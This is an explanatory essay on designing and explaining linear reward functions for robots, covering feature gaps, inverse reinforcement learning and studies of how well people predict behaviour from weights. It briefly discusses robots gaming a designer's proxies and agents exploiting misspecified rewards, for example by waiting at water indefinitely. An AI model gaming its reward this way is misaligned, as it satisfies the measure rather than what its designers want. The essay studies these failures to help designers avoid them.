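The designer first lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are fundamental objectives. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimize time", and "drive safely" leads to "minimize collisions". The designer then picks one or more measurable outcomes for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration for "minimize time".

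The next step removes redundant outcomes. The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest selection that covers everything the designer cares about. Suppose a spill sensor for the coffee robot costs 10, a tilt sensor 2 and an accelerometer 3, and the graph shows that tilt and acceleration cause spills. The algorithm picks the tilt sensor and the accelerometer, which cost 5 together, and spills count as covered.

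This procedure would catch some gaps, because asking why the robot should keep its gripper away from people quickly brings up injuries, which elbows can also cause. But the paper's table of examples measures "minimize collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the impact slows the car by about 0.45 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, that is an acceleration of about 4.5 m/s². An emergency stop that saves the pedestrian reaches about 8 m/s², so it scores worse than the collision. Peak jerk might correctly rank the collision as worse, since an impact builds up faster than braking, but a pothole can also cause a lot of jerk.

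Shi and Knox recognise that a robot may game a designer's proxies. They recommend using several, so that the robot can game all of them at once only by doing roughly what the designer wants. A contact sensor and the closest distance to a pedestrian would be good additions here, but the designer has to notice the problem before adding them.

The covering step assumes that the designer can determine the causes, and the algorithm can't detect a cause that is missing from the graph. Even if the list of causes is complete, their sum may not predict the outcome. Tilting a cup by 5° for 12 seconds and by 60° for one second both total 60 degree-seconds, but only the second empties the cup.

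### Why learning the weights doesn't reveal the gap

Suppose the coffee robot can't detect people and works out "seconds near people" from a map of occupied desks. The teacher gives all the demonstrations in the morning, when everyone is sitting at a desk, so the map gives the right numbers for all four routes. For any choice of weights, each demonstration then has the same probability whether the reward uses the map or the real positions of people. The learned weights, their intervals and the accuracy on held-out morning choices are also the same, and more morning demonstrations won't distinguish the two rewards.

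At noon, a queue forms along route B and adds 10 seconds near people. With a = b = 1, the robot still takes B, even though B's total penalty is now 25 and A's is 16. The weights are right, but the robot multiplies one of them by the wrong feature value.

If the designer lists two correlated features, their covariance matrix at least shows that the data can't separate them. Here the designer lists only one, and the data don't include the other quantity.

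Experiments can also hide the difference between a feature's name and what it measures. Merker and colleagues told participants to "stay away from the human" and then scored the learned reward with the same horizontal gripper distance the robot had used to learn it. If a participant rejected a motion because the elbow came too close, the score could only count that answer as a mistake.

Even when the examples include cases where a feature's name and the quantity it measures differ, the difference appears in the fit only as noise or as a change in other weights. In Bıyık's ball-tossing task, the basket feature is exp(−3d), where d is the ball's final distance to the closest basket, so it has the same value whether the ball lands in the near red basket or the distant green one. A preference for the green basket can therefore only show up in the weights on other features, such as how far the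 ball travels, which may be why some people seemed to like long throws.

Merker and colleagues cite methods in which the robot checks how well its features can explain a person's behaviour and flags any behaviour they can't explain. The designer may still have to work out which formula is at fault.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also covers rewards that the features can't express exactly. The extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the weighted sum. That difference is large when a robot leans on someone's shoulder, and this one state is enough to make the guarantee weak.

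### Testing the feature itself

A designer can find many of these gaps without any learning by computing the feature on trajectories built by hand. The table shows this for "human", assuming the program measures distance to a vertical line through the person's body and the chest is 0.15 m from that line.

| Trajectory | Total of "human" (m) |
|---|---|
| Gripper 0.5 m away at all 21 points | 10.50 |
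| The same, with the elbow on the person's shoulder | 10.50 |
| The same, with a tray that reaches the person | 10.50 |
| The same, but the gripper presses on the chest at one point | 10.15 |
| The same, but the gripper passes a metre above the head at one point | 10.00 |

A higher value is supposed to be better. This feature does not penalize touching the person with the elbow or the tray, and it scores pressing on the chest higher than passing well above the head.

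Trajectories with known feature values also catch coding errors. In the driving simulator, a car at the centre of its lane, at the target speed, pointing straight ahead and far from other traffic should score 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the designer then moves the other car on top of it for one step, any feature meant to record the closest approach should change sharply, but the minimum of the closeness expression wouldn't change.

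The designer should also look at the extremes of each feature. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories for each scene, and the designer could sort them by each feature and watch the ten highest and the ten lowest. To find the cases in between, the designer can compute a second measure, the smallest distance from any joint to the person, and watch the trajectories that the two measures rank most differently.

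Stored trajectories may not include the behaviour that exploits a feature. For example, random arm motions would seldom flip a brick onto its top. The designer can look for such behaviour by running the planner or learning algorithm in simulation with a single feature as the whole reward, once with a positive weight and once with a negative one. If an arm is rewarded only for the height of the brick's bottom face, the designer could see it flip the brick before working on the other weights.

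On a real robot, the designer also needs to compare the feature with a measurement from outside the robot's software. Someone with a stopwatch could follow the coffee robot at noon and time how long it spends near people.

A formula short enough to compute will always leave something out, but the designer can at least name the feature after what it computes. A colleague who sees a weight on "horizontal gripper distance, summed over 21 points" is more likely to notice that the feature ignores the robot's elbow than one who sees a weight on "human".

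## Can people predict a robot's behaviour from its weights?

A colleague who finds "a = 1, b = 1" in the coffee robot's configuration file can repeat the two numbers, but also needs the table of routes and some arithmetic to predict which route the robot will take. Someone who has watched the robot take route B every day can predict tomorrow's trip without knowing the weights, since any trade-off rate between 2/3 and 2 produces the same trips. But if B closes, this observer can't tell whether the robot will switch to A, C or D. People who call a linear reward readable may mean either that someone can state the weights or that someone can predict what the robot will do.

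### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned an experiment on how best to explain linear rewards to people. They distinguish two kinds of explanation. One presents features and weights, either all of them, only the most important ones, or a few broader concepts that each combine several features. The other presents behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories or the robot's choices in states where a mistake would have serious consequences. They warn that someone who understands every weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan.

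They therefore proposed four tests.

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes which factors the robot uses and which matter more | Overlap with the robot's own features and weight comparisons |
| Feature selection | Picks the real features from a list that includes false ones, and weights them | The same overlap |
| Preference | Picks the best of several trajectories by the robot's reward | Share of correct answers |
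| Best demonstration | Demonstrates what the robot should do | Reward of the demonstration as a share of the best possible |

The first two tests measure knowledge of the weights, and the last two measure knowledge of the behaviour that follows from them. Suppose the coffee robot uses a = b = 1 and a person believes that b is 1.5. In free response, the person names both features correctly but says that time near people has the larger weight. Their answer and the correct one share two of four distinct items, so the score is 0.5. The person also answers three of the six questions about pairs of routes correctly, for a score of 0.5, but demonstrates route B and scores 1. Another person may state the weights exactly but skip the arithmetic and demonstrate the shortest route, A. That person scores 1 in free response and 15/16, or 0.94, for the demonstration, with the ratio inverted because these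 rewards are negative.

Weights depend on units. If the designer stored length in centimetres, a test that scored people's answers against the raw weights would penalise someone for correctly saying that a metre and a second count equally.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people reported more workload and understood the reward less well as the number of features grew. Stating the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Describing it through broader concepts was the next most effective method, and was associated with lower workload when there were many features. Sanneman and Shah had expected examples of behaviour to work better than statements of weights in complex tasks, but the results contradicted this, at least where complexity means more features. However, their 2021 plan counts the four test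 scores equally in the total, and people who have just read the weights have an obvious advantage on two of the tests.

Later work suggests that knowing a robot's features and weights is distinct from knowing its policy. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how well a person's reward matches a robot's. She then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many scores, and found two, the similarity of the features and weights and the similarity of the resulting policies.

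*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) found that more accurate explanations of a reward did not reliably improve people's knowledge of the policy. The researchers generated simplified explanations automatically by grouping situations with similar rewards. For the coffee robot, such an explanation might give A and B a cost of about 15.5 and C and D a cost of about 17. This is easier to remember than four separate costs, but a reader can no longer tell that B is better than A. The researchers call the error in predicting the reward from an explanation its distortion. Participants saw explanations of rewards for two tasks, moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, lower distortion was associated with better answers about the features, but it was significantly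 associated with better knowledge of the policy only in the grid task. The researchers think the colour task's more complicated pictures may explain the difference.

### Examples of behaviour

A designer can also show people well-chosen trips instead of the weights. Sanneman and Shah describe a 2019 study in which Huang and colleagues showed people demonstrations of an agent's behaviour, then asked them to identify its best trajectory. Huang and colleagues chose some demonstrations for observers who draw exact conclusions and others for observers who draw approximate ones. They assumed that people already knew which features the agent used.

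In the coffee building, an exact observer who sees the robot take B concludes that the trade-off rate is between 2/3 and 2. Seeing ninety-nine more trips along B doesn't narrow that range. If B is then closed and the robot takes A, the upper limit falls to 8/7. Most people probably reason less precisely and may conclude only that the robot favours short routes, so a designer who plans for an exact observer could show too few examples. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024) also treats people as learners who infer a reward roughly as inverse reinforcement learning does.

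A robot's preference questions can also work as examples. If a person has chosen C over A several times and the robot asks the same question again, the person can tell that the robot is still uncertain whether the rate is above 1.2.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations that fall between weights and examples. In the study, 124 non-experts watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that split the reward the agent expected from each action into its sources, some saw maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants were scored on how well they predicted the agent's actions and described its method. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

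For the coffee robot, such bars would show 10 and 6 for route A and 12 and 3 for route B, so the reader would only have to add. The game agent's expected rewards came from a learned model, so the comparison is loose. But if bars alone don't clearly help people predict an agent, a list of weights is unlikely to do better, because the reader also has to do the multiplication.

### Experts who write the numbers themselves

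People who choose the weights should be best able to predict the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this with 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning at four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 22 were graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

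Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward is linear, with four weights, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each weight's feature equals 1 in that combination and 0 in the others.

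Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its performance with the best possible. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed. So 53% of the experts had written a reward that was wrong for at least one layout. All the participants had trained agents during the session, but the program placed the food and water at random each time, and a reward that worked in one layout could fail in another.

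Most of the errors came from grading the four situations one at a time, which the expert did in 83% of the sessions. One participant set "neither hungry nor thirsty" to 1 because it was the best situation and "both" to −1 because it was the worst, then gave 0.3 to "hungry but not thirsty" and −0.35 to "thirsty but not hungry". Because the agent adds up rewards over time, its best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of situations.

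A rough calculation shows that an agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going back and forth to eat. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller, 4 × 4 grid. An agent that becomes thirsty at the food loses about 9 points walking back to the water, earns 2.7 on the way out again and collects about 10 while eating, because it can expect about ten steps before thirst returns. That comes to 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never becomes thirsty on the way out. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and averages 0.17 if it is thirsty one step in ten. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how reward accumulates or how often the agent would visit each situation.

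The experts also tended to fit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They then trained three standard algorithms on every reward each person had tried. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward beat the final one with at least one algorithm by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Some of these leads may be luck, because there were several discarded rewards, three algorithms and only ten training runs for each combination. Luck is unlikely to explain others, such as the participant who replaced a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one that gave 0.2.

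Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 settings of the four numbers and ranked the settings by performance. The rankings at different discount factors were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. The coffee robot compares four routes exactly, so its weights and the table are enough to predict its choice. Predicting the behaviour of an agent that learns by trial and error also requires knowing the algorithm, the algorithm's settings and how long the agent trains.

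### Comparing orderings instead of reading numbers

If experts predict behaviour badly from four numbers, a designer can instead check the reward against a person's judgements of behaviour. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025, does this with Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward ranks the same set, and the coefficient is

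(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ counts the pairs that only the person ties. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1. The designer doesn't need to know the person's true weights. Potential shaping, such as the bonus at the west door, doesn't change the coefficient as long as all the trajectories start in the same way.

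The person can also rank gambles. Suppose a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. They would agree with the reward on the other five pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

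That looks like fairly good agreement, but the coefficient counts every pair equally, and the one reversed pair decides whether a dangerous car should leave the garage. For the coffee robot, the true penalties (1, 0.7) and the learned ones (1, 1.9) get a coefficient of 0, although both favour route B. Penalties of (1, 0.67) and (1, 0.66) get 0.67, although the robot takes route B with the first and route A with the second. Muslimani and colleagues compare whole rankings because they also care about how an agent behaves while it is still learning. A designer who only wants to know the robot's final choice needs a different check.

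Eleven people who had studied, researched or worked with reinforcement learning took part in a test of the coefficient. In each round, a participant saw two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and had to choose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each of the three conditions had four rounds.

| Condition | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
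| The two rewards alone | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

With the rewards alone, 55% of the participants scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Three others made no mistakes, but one of them still wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not, and the times don't include the work of producing the ranking.

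A reader could have identified the better reward in all 12 pairs by choosing the one with the lower weight for "hungry but not thirsty". In 11 of them, the worse reward makes that weight positive, which rewards the agent for waiting at the water. In one pair, the rewards differ only in this weight, and raising it from 0 to 1.5 cuts the average number of steps without hunger from 31.6 to 1.2. Jumps like this happen when weights cross a boundary between behaviour regions.

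The expert ranking in this study came from counting steps without hunger, not from a person, and the researchers used the same count to decide which reward was better. The experiment therefore shows that people choose well when the coefficient is reliable, but not how reliable it would be if a person made the ranking. Although 91% of participants thought the coefficient improved their understanding of the rewards, the researchers didn't ask them to predict what an agent would do.

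The number of trajectories ranked also matters. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with those computed from 1,200, and with 25 trajectories the correlation was 0.93. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026) replaces the person's ranking with a generated sequence of steadily better policies and compares the reward with that. This saves work, but the comparison no longer reflects the person's own view of which behaviour is better.

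### Small tasks and trained readers

Both studies of people choosing rewards used the same small world, Hungry Thirsty, which has four weights, and Booth and colleagues name the single task as a limitation. Their participants were students and researchers who knew how reinforcement learning works. The office manager who has to approve a coffee robot would presumably find the weights harder to interpret. But Hungry Thirsty is hard because people must work out how rewards add up over 200 steps with random interruptions. Comparing four fixed routes is much easier, so the 53% failure rate may not carry over to a task like that.

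There is little evidence about how well people understand longer lists of weights. In the 2022 experiments, understanding fell as features were added, but the results don't show how well people would understand a reward with 24 features, like the helicopter's. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes a related gap in that researchers have studied how agents learn from people's feedback much more than how people can tell whether their feedback improved the agent.
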